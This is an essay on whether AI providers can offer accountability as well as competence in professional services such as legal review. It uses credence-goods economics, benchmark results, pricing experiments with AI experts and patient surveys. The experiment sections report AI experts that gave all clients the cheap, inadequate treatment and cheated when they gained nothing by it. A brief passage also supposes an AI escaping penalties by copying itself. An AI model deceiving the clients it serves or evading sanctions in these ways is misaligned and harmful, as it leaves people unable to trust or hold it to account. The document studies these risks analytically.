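# Can AI providers supply accountability as well as competence in professional services?

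## What clients buy from a professional besides skill

People buy professional services, such as diagnoses, audits, tax returns and contract reviews, from trained experts who usually know much more than they do. A shop owner who signs a lease after a lawyer has read it may never find out whether the lawyer missed a clause. Economists call such services credence goods, because the buyer cannot judge their quality even after receiving them. Partly for that reason, most countries license professionals, impose duties on them towards their clients, and let courts order careless practitioners to pay compensation.

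Until recently, the people who did professional work were also accountable for it, personally or through their firm. AI systems have begun to separate the work from the accountability. A system can read a contract in minutes for a few dollars, but a client cannot sue the system. The company that sells the work may be able to take on that accountability, or clients may refuse to rely on the work until a human accepts liability for it.

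Six parties have a stake in the use of AI in professional services. The client pays for the work and lives with the result. The professional is the trained and usually licensed person who has traditionally done the work. The AI provider sells AI-delivered work to the client. The model developer trains the underlying model. It may also be the provider, but a start-up can sell contract reviews that run on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI. The insurer collects premiums and pays when faulty work harms a client. The regulator, which may be a state agency or a professional body such as a bar association, decides who may practise and can withdraw that permission.

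### Competence and accountability

Competence is how likely the work is to be right for the client. Accountability means that when the work is wrong, the provider has to explain what it did and compensate the client, and stands to lose something of value.

These three parts of accountability often occur separately. A hospital may explain a failed operation candidly and pay nothing, while a software company may refund a customer without explaining what went wrong. Insurance separates the client's compensation from the professional's loss. When a lawyer's insurer pays the client, the lawyer pays only the uninsured part of the claim and a higher premium next year, and perhaps loses some reputation. If a regulator suspends the lawyer, the lawyer loses a livelihood but the client receives nothing.

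In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) summarizes how scholars of government usually define accountability. An agent is accountable to a forum (whoever is entitled to judge it) if the forum can request information about the agent's actions, discuss that information with the agent, and sanction the agent. Kun's example is the Magna Carta of 1215, under which English barons could bring the king a complaint, demand redress, and resort to force if none came. Kun argues that there is no accountability if the forum cannot sanction the agent. The definition has no separate step for compensation, because Kun treats rewards and punishments as ways to steer future conduct. Clients who have lost money also want it back, so accountability in professional services needs to include compensation as well as sanctions.

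*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) uses a more practical definition from medicine, in which Emanuel and Emanuel asked who is accountable in any health care arrangement, for which activities, and by what procedure. In a contract review, the lawyer and the firm might be accountable before a court or a bar association for the care they took over the text, though not for whether the deal was wise.

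Reliability is how consistently a provider gets the work right over many cases, so it belongs with competence rather than accountability. A careless lawyer with generous insurance can be accountable without being reliable, and an excellent free chatbot can be reliable even though its owner disclaims all responsibility. Transparency makes it easier for a client to demand and check an explanation, but a complete log of an AI system's steps does not compensate anyone for a mistake. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, defines accountability as also requiring a standard for the work, someone entitled to apply it, and consequences for failure.

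Blame is easily confused with accountability because angry clients want both. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes answerability as an obligation to explain and justify, with blame fitting only if the explanation fails. A surgeon whose patient dies of an unforeseeable reaction owes the family an explanation but may deserve no blame. Compensation doesn't require blame either, since a manufacturer can honour a warranty without admitting wrongdoing.

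The company that provides an AI system is the natural candidate to be held accountable, whatever one thinks about holding the system itself accountable, because a company already has property, signs contracts and appears in court. *No One to Blame* (2026) treats sanctions against an AI system as conceptually empty because the system has no awareness of punishment. One reply, in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), is that a system with its own property would have something to lose and so could respond to penalties, though it might also copy itself and escape them under a new identity.

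### A contract review in numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a client loses $50,000 if a contract reviewer misses a bad clause. A lawyer charges $1,500 and misses the clause in 2% of cases. When the lawyer misses it, the client recovers 60% of the loss on average, leaving $20,000 unrecovered. An AI service charges $20, misses the clause in 1% of cases and pays no compensation. The client's expected cost is the price plus the chance of an error times the unrecovered loss.

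| | Price | Chance of error | Loss the client keeps | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | $1,500 | 2% | $20,000 | $1,900 |
| AI service | $20 | 1% | $50,000 | $520 |

A client who knew these error rates should buy the AI review. The compensation the lawyer would pay for an error is worth $600 on average (2% of $30,000), far less than the difference in price. Even if the AI service erred as often as the lawyer, it would cost the client $1,020.

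A 1% chance of losing $50,000 has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $500, but a small firm that a $50,000 loss would bankrupt may not see the two as equivalent. That firm needs insurance, and hiring a lawyer is an expensive way to buy it.

The client, however, does not know the error rates. Suppose it has heard about lawyers who filed invented case citations from a chatbot, and guesses that the AI service misses the clause 5% of the time. The AI review now has an expected cost of $2,520, so the client goes to the lawyer. Without compensation, the client would choose the AI service only if it believed the service's error rate was below about 3.8%. If the AI provider also covered 60% of the loss, at the same $20 price, that threshold would rise to 9.4%, and the client with the 5% guess would buy. The review would be no better than before, but the client's expected cost would depend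 less on an error rate that it cannot check.

Compensation also changes what the provider does. Suppose a second check costs $50 per contract and cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.5%, saving clients $250 on average. A provider that pays nothing for errors has no financial reason to make the check, because clients cannot see it and will not pay more for it. A provider that covers 60% of losses makes the check because it saves $150 in payouts. Kun cites the political scientist Mark Bovens for the general point that people who expect a bad verdict adjust their conduct beforehand.

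All this arithmetic rests on an assumption that favours the AI service, namely that it errs half as often as the lawyer.

### How competent AI is in late 2026

The broadest test of AI on paid work is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), built from 240 freelance projects that human professionals had already completed. The median project took the human 11.5 hours. Evaluators compare the AI's work with the human's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. In October 2025 the best AI agent passed on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 the best result was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 (*Claude Fable 5.2*, benchmark table). On this evidence, AI is improving so fast that no argument that depends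 on it being bad at the work will be safe for long. However, the projects are mostly things like design, architecture, video and data analysis, and the index excludes work that requires dealing with people, which is a large part of what a doctor or lawyer does.

Law has tougher tests, such as Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, in which an AI agent works through a client matter with documents and spreadsheets and passes only if it meets every grading criterion. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that the best model passed about 7% of tasks in May 2026. On November 19, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a version of the test that the evaluation company Vals AI runs, with a pass rate of 27.08%. Models do better at legal research, where the best full-pass rate rose from 48% in July to 55% in October. These figures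 are not error rates in the sense of the contract example, because a failed task may contain only one omission that would never have harmed the client, and a routine lease is easier than a benchmark written to challenge the models. Still, given these results, an error rate of 1% looks optimistic for complicated matters.

Results are similar for office work outside the licensed professions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in the October round scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the newer models tested met Epoch's standard for an employee.

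For a client, the kind of error matters as much as the number. Invented facts used to make bad AI work easier to spot, but they have become rare in the best systems. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1*, another version of the Harvey test, is about 0.03 material fabrications per task. Mollick (2026) observes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors and have become harder to describe. An omission is much harder to notice than a court case that does not exist. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of 413 research questions by practising attorneys, illustrates this. The best of the thirteen models tested earned 85% of the available partial credit but got only 42.9% of the answers completely right. Most of its answers lacked something that a lawyer considered necessary, and a lay reader would have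 had little chance of telling which answers were incomplete.

### The argument for a liable human

Many professionals, and some of their clients, draw a conclusion from all this that is roughly the following argument.

1. Clients cannot judge the quality of expert work.
2. So they buy it only if someone answers for it.
3. Only a licensed human can answer for it.
4. So clients will not trust AI-delivered work without a liable human behind it.

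The claim about clients' judgment is the strongest of the four, and the AI evidence mostly supports it. Judging work is hard even for professionals. Three attorneys who graded the same AI answers for Drozdov and colleagues, with the criteria in front of them, agreed only about 83% of the time. On one architecture project in the Remote Labor Index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, and only someone who opened the 3D file could see that the 3D model was malformed. The claim is weaker for large companies, whose own lawyers can review an outside firm's work.

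It is less clear whether clients therefore insist on having someone accountable for the work. In support of the idea, Trincado-Munoz, Cordasco and Vorley (2024) argue in *The dark side of AI in professional services* that fiduciary duty (the professional's obligation to put the client's interest first) has so far protected clients who know less than their advisers. Without it, they warn, professional services could become a "market for lemons", George Akerlof's term for a market in which buyers cannot tell good from bad and good sellers suffer as a result. This is a theoretical prediction, and people's behaviour in court does not fully match it. For nearly two decades, between 9.5% and 12.1% of non-prisoner civil cases in US federal courts involved someone without a lawyer. Zhang and colleagues found that the share reached 16.8% in fiscal 2025, and they link the rise to cheap AI drafting.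 These litigants went ahead with no professional accountable for the work. But household spending on lawyers did not fall over the same years, so many of them may not have planned to hire one anyway, and the court records do not show who used AI.

Price probably explains much of what clients buy. *The accountability premium*, an LLRX essay on the future of lawyers, distinguishes professional assurance from financial cover. Some clients want a respected person to exercise judgment and take responsibility. Others only want to be repaid if the advice turns out wrong, and an insurer or an AI company can do that as well as a lawyer can. Many people with an unpaid invoice or an expiring lease can afford neither, and their realistic alternative to an AI answer is a downloaded form or nothing.

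The claim that only a licensed human can be held accountable is the part of the argument most open to challenge. In The Open University's *'Sue me, please'*, law graduate Freddie Spindler argues that a tradesperson has a name and an address for the claim form, whereas the victim of a faulty robot may have to chase a manufacturer, a software supplier and a local contractor across several countries. That difficulty is real, but it comes from the number of companies involved and their locations. A company with a local office, a clear contract and enough insurance could be easier to hold to account than the bad builder in Spindler's own example, whose van disappears when the customer asks for receipts.

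A licensed human offers clients several things besides skill: a person who can explain and feel shame, a permission that a regulator can revoke, and a legal duty to pay for harm. A company can take on the duty to pay, but whether it can hold a licence depends on the law. Only clients' choices can show whether they would miss the person once the money is secure. Buying a service may not mean trusting it, since someone can pay $20 for a contract review without trusting it very much.

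## Why clients cannot judge expert work, and what liability changes

A contract review is hard to judge whether it costs $20 or $1,500, because a client cannot easily tell from the finished review whether it was done well. Most purchases are easier to judge. A buyer can inspect a coat before paying for it, and can tell whether a bottle of wine was worth the money after drinking it. Economists call the coat a search good and the wine an experience good, following work by Phillip Nelson in 1970. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added a third kind, credence goods, whose quality is hard to judge even after purchase.

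With many credence goods, the client can see whether the problem was solved but not what solving it required. Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, gives two medical examples. A patient feels just as well after losing a healthy appendix as after losing a diseased one. A wisdom tooth that was in perfect condition at the last check-up may later start to hurt, so the pain does not show that the dentist missed anything. Legal work can be even harder to judge. A bad clause in a lease may do no harm for years, and the client has no result to look at until the landlord uses it.

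### Three ways to cheat a client

Undertreatment is doing too little to solve the client's problem, such as putting a cast on a fracture that needs surgery or skimming a lease that needs a close reading. Overtreatment is doing more than the problem needs, such as removing a healthy appendix or suing to collect a debt when one stern letter would have been enough. Overcharging is billing for work that the expert did not do, as when a dentist fits a crown and also charges for a root canal, or a lawyer spends half an hour on a standard will and bills for six hours.

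Clients sometimes notice undertreatment because the problem persists. When they are overtreated or overcharged, the problem is gone, so they have little reason to ask questions.

There is some evidence that experts use this freedom. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. The Swiss figure proves little alone, because doctors may simply be reluctant patients. Research on American births provides stronger evidence that the frequency of Caesarean deliveries moves with the gap between the fees for Caesarean and normal births.

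### The standard model in numbers

Dulleck and Kerschbamer put all three kinds of cheating into one model, which has become the standard one. The numbers used here come from the laboratory experiments in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011). Erlei (2025) used the same numbers in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, in experiments with AI systems in the expert's role.

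The client knows that something is wrong but not how serious it is. Half of all problems are big and half are small. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds. A solved problem is worth 10 to the client and an unsolved one nothing. A client who stays out of the market gets 1.6. Four experts each post two prices in whole numbers, one per treatment, and four clients choose among them. The chosen expert learns for certain which problem the client has, treats it, and charges one of the two posted prices. The client cannot walk away after the diagnosis. Experts care only about money but behave honestly when cheating would gain them nothing, and clients know all this.

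If every client got the right treatment, the average cost would be 4 and the average gain would be 6, which the client and the expert would split through the price.

With no rule at all, the expert gives everyone the cheap treatment, because that saves 4 on every big problem, and charges the higher posted price, because nobody can check. Clients foresee this. The treatment will work half the time, so it is worth 5 to them on average, and at a price of 3 or less they still do better than the 1.6 they get from staying out. Competition holds the price at 3, since the expert would earn nothing at 2. A client with a small problem gains 7 and a client with a big one loses 3, for an average gain of 2. The expert earns 1, and half of the possible gain is lost.

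Verifiability means that the client can see which treatment the expert performed, though not whether it was the one needed. The expert must then charge the listed price for that treatment, so overcharging is impossible. The expert's choice of treatment now depends on the margin, which is the price minus the cost. An expert with a bigger margin on the costly treatment gives it to everybody, and an expert with a bigger margin on the cheap treatment gives everybody that. Clients can work this out from the price list. If they expect the costly treatment every time, the best price that competition can offer them is 7, which leaves them 3. If they expect the cheap one every time, the best price is 3, which leaves them 2 on average. With a list of 3 and 7, the margin is 1 on both treatments, so the expert has no reason to lie about which one is needed. The client gets the right treatment, pays 5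 on average and keeps 5, so experts with any other list lose their clients.

The model assumes that liability makes the expert solve the client's problem, and that the rule works perfectly and at no cost. Experts therefore use the costly treatment for big problems and the cheap one for small problems, where the costly one would only add expense. Clients cannot tell which treatment they received, so experts always charge the higher price. Clients expect this overcharging and compare experts only on the higher price, which competition brings down to 5, one more than the average cost. The client always has the problem solved and earns 5.

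| Rule | What the client pays | What the expert does | Client earns | Expert earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Cheap treatment for everyone | 2 | 1 |
| Verifiability | 3 or 7 | Right treatment, matching price | 5 | 1 |
| Model liability | 5 | Right treatment, always the higher price | 5 | 1 |

The overcharging under liability does no damage because the price of 5 is also the average bill under verifiability. It works like insurance, since clients with small problems pay more than their treatment costs and clients with big problems pay 5 for treatment that costs 6. A lawyer's flat fee for a lease review works the same way.

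Competition affects how the gain is split, but not whether the treatment is right. A single expert under model liability would charge 8, the highest price at which a client still prefers buying to staying out. The client would have the problem solved and be left with 2.

### The experiment with 936 students

In theory, then, liability and verifiability are equally good. Dulleck and colleagues tested this on 936 students, who played the game for 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four clients and earned 14 euros on average. The researchers created 16 versions of the market by switching four features on and off: liability, verifiability, competition between sellers, and reputation, meaning that clients could recognize a seller they had dealt with before. In every version, sellers without a client and clients who stayed out each received 1.6.

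The versions with competition and without reputation come closest to the derivation above.

| Rule | Clients who bought | Share of possible gain achieved | Big problems undertreated | Client's earnings, predicted | Client's earnings, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 13% | 73% | about 2 | 1.21 |
| Verifiability | 88% | 34% | 53% | about 5 | 2.18 |
| Model liability | 99% | 92% | not possible | about 5 | 4.56 |

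Liability did almost exactly what the theory predicts. Verifiability fell far short of its predicted effect, and adding it to liability brought no improvement. Without competition, when the program paired each client with one seller at random, verifiability did not help. The market achieved 16% of the possible gain with verifiability, 18% with no rule and 84% with liability. In both markets without liability, clients earned less than the 1.6 they would have earned by staying out.

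Part of the reason lies in the prices. Under verifiability an expert can show honesty only by earning the same margin on both treatments, and without competition only about 4% of the price lists had equal margins. The most common list charged 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the costly one. The seller earns 4 on the first and 2 on the second, and so has an incentive to undertreat. The list still looks fair, because both sides earn 3 on average if the seller treats honestly. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suspected something like this in 2006. A garage would need to earn as much on a fuse as on an engine, and they doubted that customers would accept the resulting price for a fuse.

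Equal margins did not guarantee honesty either, as sellers still gave the costly treatment to about 40% of the clients who needed only the cheap one. Dulleck and colleagues attribute this to how people feel about each other's earnings. Suppose the cheap treatment is priced at 4 and the costly one at 8. The seller earns 2 from either, but a client with a small problem earns 6 from the cheap treatment and 2 from the costly one. A seller who resents the client's better deal can remove that advantage at no cost by providing the costly treatment. Under liability, the seller charges the higher price anyway, so an unnecessary costly treatment costs the seller 4 and the client nothing. The explanation fits the data and requires only that some sellers feel this way.

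Clients also reacted more strongly to undertreatment than to overcharging, which they could not detect. In the markets without liability and competition, 57% of clients bought again in the round after a treatment that worked, compared with 32% after one that failed.

Sellers' decency partly substituted for rules. With no liability, verifiability, competition or reputation, the theory predicts no trade at all, because a seller who can charge only 3 would rather take the 1.6 available for not trading. Yet 45% of clients bought, and 27% of sellers gave the right treatment in every round. Adding reputation to the same market raised the share of clients who bought to 63%, but undertreatment stayed about the same (56%, against 53% without reputation), so the extra trust mostly benefited sellers. However, clients in this experiment remembered only their own dealings, and public reviews might work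 better.

### Model liability and legal liability

Liability in this experiment was a rule of the game that prevented the seller from choosing the cheap treatment when a client had a big problem. Real clients instead have legal liability, under which the expert must pay for harm, but the client has to prove the claim and then collect the money.

In the model, an expert who undertreats a big problem saves 4. Suppose that a client whose problem stays unsolved can sue for the full 10, and that suing is free. Liability then changes the treatment only if more than 40% of these clients succeed. If one in five succeeds, the expert expects to pay 2 to save 4, and goes on undertreating. The payouts average 1 across all clients, so the price rises from 3 to 4. The client pays 1 more, gets 1 back on average, and still earns 2. If half succeed, the expert expects to pay 5 to save 4, and so gives the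 right treatment. The price becomes 5 and the client earns 5, as under model liability.

The same arithmetic applies to carelessness. In the contract example, a second check cost the provider $50 and saved clients $250 on average. A provider that expects to bear less than a fifth of its clients' losses will skip the check.

Depending on the work, real success rates probably often fall below such thresholds. Dulleck and Kerschbamer list the difficulties. A bad repair may hold for months, and by the time the car breaks down something else may be to blame. Many illnesses have no treatment that works for certain, so a failed treatment does not show that the doctor made a mistake. A court cannot measure pain, which a patient may invent and a doctor may deny. Full compensation also gives clients less reason to take care. And an expert who is unsure of the diagnosis and fears a lawsuit is safer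 doing too much, which may be one reason overtreatment is a bigger problem in medicine than it was among the students.

The experiment shows how well a market does when undertreatment cannot happen, so it is not evidence that suing experts works. Legal liability comes close to preventing undertreatment only where enough undertreated clients can prove their case and collect damages.

### What an AI expert changes

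AI most obviously changes the cost of a case. Experts in the model undertreat because the right treatment costs 4 more than the wrong one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that if both treatments cost the same, experts have no motive to cheat and behave honestly without any rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI provider's quick review costs 0.2 and its thorough one 0.6. Undertreatment then saves only 0.4, and legal liability deters it once 4% of the clients it harms collect in full, so weak courts may be good enough for cheap work.

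The saving is that small only when software does all the work. If the thorough version includes an hour of a lawyer's time, it again costs much more than the cheap one, and the provider again has a motive to skimp. A surgeon's operation costs no less when an AI system recommends it, and a provider that gives away the diagnosis and earns its money on the treatment has a reason to overtreat. Low costs don't prevent overcharging either, since a provider could sell a standard and a premium review and run the same model for both.

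Under liability, the flat price of 5 depends on clients staying with the expert who diagnosed them. If second opinions are cheap, clients can leave, and a rival can offer to treat small problems for 3 and send everybody else away. Clients try the rival first. Those with big problems then go to the flat-price experts, who lose 1 on each of them and have to raise their price to 7. The average bill is still 5, and overcharging stops, because a cheap expert who exaggerates a small problem loses the client. But half of the clients now pay for two diagnoses. By Dulleck and Kerschbamer's formula, this happens whenever a diagnosis costs the client less than 2 on the model's scale.

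Having a second human expert repeat a diagnosis wastes time and money. With AI systems, the repeat may take a few minutes and cost a few dollars. Second opinions are a good remedy for overtreatment and overcharging, because a client who hears that the problem is big and expensive has good reason to ask someone else.

Second opinions are a poor remedy for undertreatment. The rival at 3 is honest only because liability forbids treating a big problem cheaply. Without liability, the rival would tell everyone that the problem is small, and clients who hear good news rarely seek another opinion. For example, a person whose lawyer has approved a lease will usually sign it without asking a second lawyer.

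AI makes it affordable to check finished work routinely with a second system, whatever the first one concluded. This could catch some undertreatment before it does harm. The client then needs a way to settle disagreements between the two systems, and even the attorneys who graded legal research answers for Drozdov and colleagues did not always agree. The systems must also use different underlying models, since two services built on the same model may miss the same clause.

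That possibility arises because an AI provider serves its clients with copies of the same system. The 2011 experiment had hundreds of sellers, some scrupulous and some greedy, and a client who met a greedy one could hope to meet a better one next time. An AI provider treats all its clients according to one policy, so if it cuts corners, it does so for everybody. Copying also makes the provider easier to study. A patient can't judge a dentist from one toothache, but someone who compared ten thousand lease reviews by the same system with the disputes that followed could estimate how often it misses a clause. No individual client can do this, so the information helps only if an auditor, an insurer or a regulator collects it. Copying could also concentrate the market. If a few companies do most of the work, the price under liability may be closer to 8 than to 5.

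An AI system can also keep a log of every step, which would bring it closer to verifiability than any human professional. The experiment suggests that this would help only modestly. Under competition, verifiability raised the share of the gain that the market achieved from 13% to 34%, while liability raised it to 92%. A log also helps only a client who can read it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer make this point about the advice to ask a mechanic for the replaced parts, which helps only a customer who can tell an oil filter from an air filter.

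Monitoring an expert may also fail to help the client. In the model in *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (Hu and Lei, 2023), a single expert sets the prices and designs a diagnostic test, and with some probability an outside monitor forces the expert to report the result truthfully. When that probability is high enough, the expert chooses a test that reveals everything and sets prices that take the entire gain. More monitoring therefore makes the expert richer and leaves the client no better off. This result depends on the expert controlling the prices, and clients should keep more of the gain under strong competition. Logs may help clients more in court. If logs raise the share of harmed clients who can prove their case from 20% to 50%, then with the model's numbers, legal liability gives the expert a reason to do the work properly, where before it only transferred money.

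The last change concerns motives, because a human adviser may be honest out of conscience or professional pride, as 27% of the sellers in the market without any rule appear to have been. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that the Hippocratic Oath may work reasonably well as a substitute for liability for individual doctors but does not work for profit-seeking institutions. With an AI expert, the company decides which model handles the case, how long it runs and what it recommends buying next, and no individual adviser stands between the company's interest and the client.

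A company can write down what its system aims for, which nobody can do for a human adviser. Erlei models a case in which clients can see that an expert maximizes the combined earnings of both sides. Such an expert never undertreats, because on a big problem the expensive treatment yields a joint gain of 4 (10 minus 6), while the cheap one yields a joint loss of 2. Even without any rule, the price is then 5 and the client earns 5, as under model liability. But clients have to believe the disclosure, and Erlei thinks some regulation may be necessary to make it credible. A client who cannot judge a lease review cannot inspect the software's objective either, so the company would have to face a penalty for misstating it.

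## Whether clients trust an AI expert that is liable

In the standard model, a client buys whenever the deal is good enough, whether the expert is a person or a machine. Real clients may care about the difference. Erlei tested this in a credence goods market with AI experts and human clients who could earn or lose real money, under the same three conditions: no rule, verifiability and model liability.

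### Human and AI experts under the same rules

Erlei set up four kinds of market, each with four experts and four clients who met only once. In the first, AI systems played both roles, in 40 simulated markets for each combination of rule and instructions. In the second, about 300 people played experts and about 300 played clients. In the third, about 600 human clients faced AI experts. In the fourth, human experts could hand their decisions to an AI system, and 610 clients chose among the experts. The AI was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024 that later models have long since surpassed. Erlei recruited the human participants online in the United States and admitted only those who correctly answered questions about the rules. Roughly 60% dropped out at that stage, so the rest probably understood the incentives better than most real clients do.

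In the third market, Erlei told the AI to maximize the earnings of the person it played for. That person collected the money but had no influence on the decisions, and clients knew this. One version of the AI was given only these instructions. Two others were also given the results of 300 earlier games, either between AI systems or between people.

| Rule | Clients who bought from human experts | Clients who bought from AI experts |
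|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 44% to 50% |
| Verifiability | 66% | 67% if the AI had seen human games, otherwise about half |
| Model liability | 78% | 77% to 78% |

With no rule, the clients who avoided the AI were right to do so. The version with only instructions charged 5 and gave everyone the cheap treatment, so its clients gained nothing on average, while clients who stayed out earned 1.6. The other two versions charged 7, so their clients lost 2 on average. Human experts behaved much better, with about 70% planning to treat all four of their clients honestly.

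Under verifiability, some clients trusted the AI when they should not have. The version that had seen human games posted prices of 4 and 8, which give equal margins and so signal honesty in the standard model. Of its clients, 67% bought, the same share as with human experts. The AI gave all of them the cheap treatment, although it gained nothing by doing so. The model's assumption that experts are honest when they gain nothing by cheating was therefore false for this AI.

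Model liability closed the gap between human and AI experts in how many clients bought. Each version of the AI had only about 200 clients, so the experiment could have missed a difference of a few points, but not one as large as the 16 to 22 points seen without a rule. No human expert stood behind the AI's decisions in this market. Clients bought because the rule guaranteed that the expert would solve their problem, and they didn't have to trust the expert. Even then, about a fifth of clients stayed out of the market, whether the expert was a person or an AI.

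The result was starker in markets with AI systems on both sides. Every AI client bought when experts were liable, and none bought in any simulation when they were not. Without liability, clients refused even when Erlei had instructed the AI experts to be fair and they would have treated clients honestly. The clients could not see those instructions and expected the experts to be dishonest.

### Who kept the gain

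Liability brought clients into the market, but AI experts then charged them much more than human experts did. The totals below cover a whole group and include the 1.6 that each client who stayed out received. Because the human groups varied in size, the clients' share is a better comparison than the totals.

| Expert under model liability | Clients earned | Experts earned | Clients' share |
|---|---|---|---|
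| Human | 10.1 | 5.2 | 66% |
| AI, instructions only | 7.61 | 12.43 | 38% |
| AI that had seen human games | 7.61 | 12.30 | 38% |
| AI that had seen AI games | 13.74 | 6.12 | 69% |

Two of the three AI versions charged 8, the monopoly price in the standard model. Each market had four experts, but all four were copies of one model and posted the same price, so none undercut the others.

The version that had seen AI games charged 6. Erlei treats this as a failure to maximize the expert's income, and the purchase rates support that reading, since 77% of clients bought at 6 and 78% at 8. A profit-seeking provider that knew this would charge 8 and earn twice as much. The experiment does not show what would happen if one provider charged 8 and another 6, because each client saw four identical offers. Once a rule guarantees the result, clients who can't judge the work can still compare prices, but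 only if providers' prices differ.

In the AI-only markets, the experts' instructions determined how experts and clients divided the gain. Experts that Erlei told to maximize both sides' combined earnings kept 15.36 of the 24 available, because that goal did not depend on who received the money. Experts told to care only about fairness kept 8.32.

### Showing clients what the AI aims for

In the fourth market, a large majority of human experts let the AI set prices and choose treatments. In half of the experiment, the AI always maximized the expert's earnings. In the other half, experts who delegated could choose the AI's objective, and having that choice raised delegation by 6 to 9 percentage points. The most popular objectives were the expert's own earnings and the combined earnings of both sides. About 20% of those who delegated chose fairness, and a small majority picked an objective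 that took the client's earnings into account.

All clients saw which experts had delegated, but only some saw the AI's objective.

| Share of clients who bought | Objective hidden | Objective shown |
|---|---|---|
| AI always selfish, no rule | 70% | 56% |
| AI always selfish, verifiability | 71% | 58% |
| AI always selfish, model liability | 79% | 76% |
| Expert chose the objective, no rule | 66% | 80% |
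| Expert chose the objective, verifiability | 68% | 83% |
| Expert chose the objective, model liability | 76% | 87% |

Clients cared more about the expert's motive than about whether the expert was human. When there was no rule and the AI's objective could be chosen, disclosing that objective cut the share of clients who went to a selfish AI from 53% to 11%. The share who went to an AI that maximized combined earnings rose from 20% to 58%, and human experts who had not delegated also lost clients. With disclosure, the market achieved 74% of its possible income, compared with 52% when objectives stayed hidden and 61% in a human-only market. When every AI was selfish and clients could see this, more of them went to human experts.

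An expert would rather not disclose a selfish objective. With no rule, experts earned 1.9 on average when all AIs were selfish and clients did not know it, and 1.5 when experts chose the objective and clients saw it. Two features of the design also made disclosure look better than it otherwise would. Erlei made sure that every disclosure was true, and the experts chose their objectives without knowing that clients might see them, whereas a company that publishes its AI's objective chooses the words with customers in mind.

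### AI systems that buy on a client's behalf

People are beginning to use AI agents to shop for them, and an agent might one day choose a person's accountant. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the AI-only markets with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025. They ran 50 one-time markets for each combination of rule and objective, and 15 longer markets in which the same agents met for 16 rounds.

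In the one-time markets, every client again entered the market under liability. The selfish experts and those without an objective posted a price of 8 for both treatments, so clients again paid what a monopolist would charge. Without liability, the results were less clear-cut than Erlei's. AI clients bought from experts that maximized combined earnings, and these experts charged so little that they lost money. Under verifiability, all the AI clients also bought from the experts without an objective, which charged 4 on average for the cheap treatment and gave it to everyone. A client who paid 4 for this treatment, which works half the time, gained 1 on average and would have earned more by staying out of the market.

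In the longer markets, which Erlei and Meub ran only without liability, purchases were little evidence of trust. Prices fell over the first few rounds, and from the fourth round almost every AI client bought, although the selfish experts intended to undertreat nearly every big problem. With these experts, a group of four clients earned $55 over the 16 rounds when they could recognize experts from earlier rounds and $160 when they could not. They would have earned $102 by never buying. With experts that had no objective, recognition helped clients, who earned $184 with it and $103 without. Erlei and Meub conclude that the AI clients looked mainly at the price and did not work out the incentives that the price list gave the expert.

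A newer model may bargain better, but a client still can't take an AI agent's willingness to buy from an expert as a sign that the expert is honest. Someone who sends an agent to find an expert needs that expert to be liable as much as someone who chooses without help.

### What people say about responsibility

Participants in these experiments risked a few dollars, and liability was certain to be enforced. Patients risk much more, and researchers have asked many of them who should be responsible when AI is used in their care. They usually do this with choice experiments, also called conjoint surveys, in which respondents choose repeatedly between imaginary services that differ in several features. The researchers infer from these choices how much each feature matters to respondents.

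The strongest survey evidence for the need for a liable human comes from Denmark. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey in which 1,027 adults chose between hospital AI systems. Whether the physician or the system was responsible for the final decision carried 46.8% of the weight in their choices, compared with 27.3% for whether anyone could explain the decision and only 6.6% for how well the system performed. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Toh, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an adapted version of the survey, given to 596 people in Singapore in 2023. Responsibility again carried the most weight, at 31.5%, just ahead of explanation at 27.7%.

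These figures are weaker evidence about liable companies than they seem. Respondents could make either the doctor or "the system" responsible, but not the hospital or the company that made the system, and making software responsible may well have sounded like making nobody responsible. Performance was also bound to look unimportant, because the worst system on offer was as good as a doctor. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including worse systems would probably have given performance more weight.

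Other questionnaires give different rankings. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 studies that used choice experiments, covering 30 uses of AI in health care. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the 30. Five studies included responsibility as a feature. It came first in two, the Danish survey and its Singaporean adaptation, and effectiveness came first in the other three.

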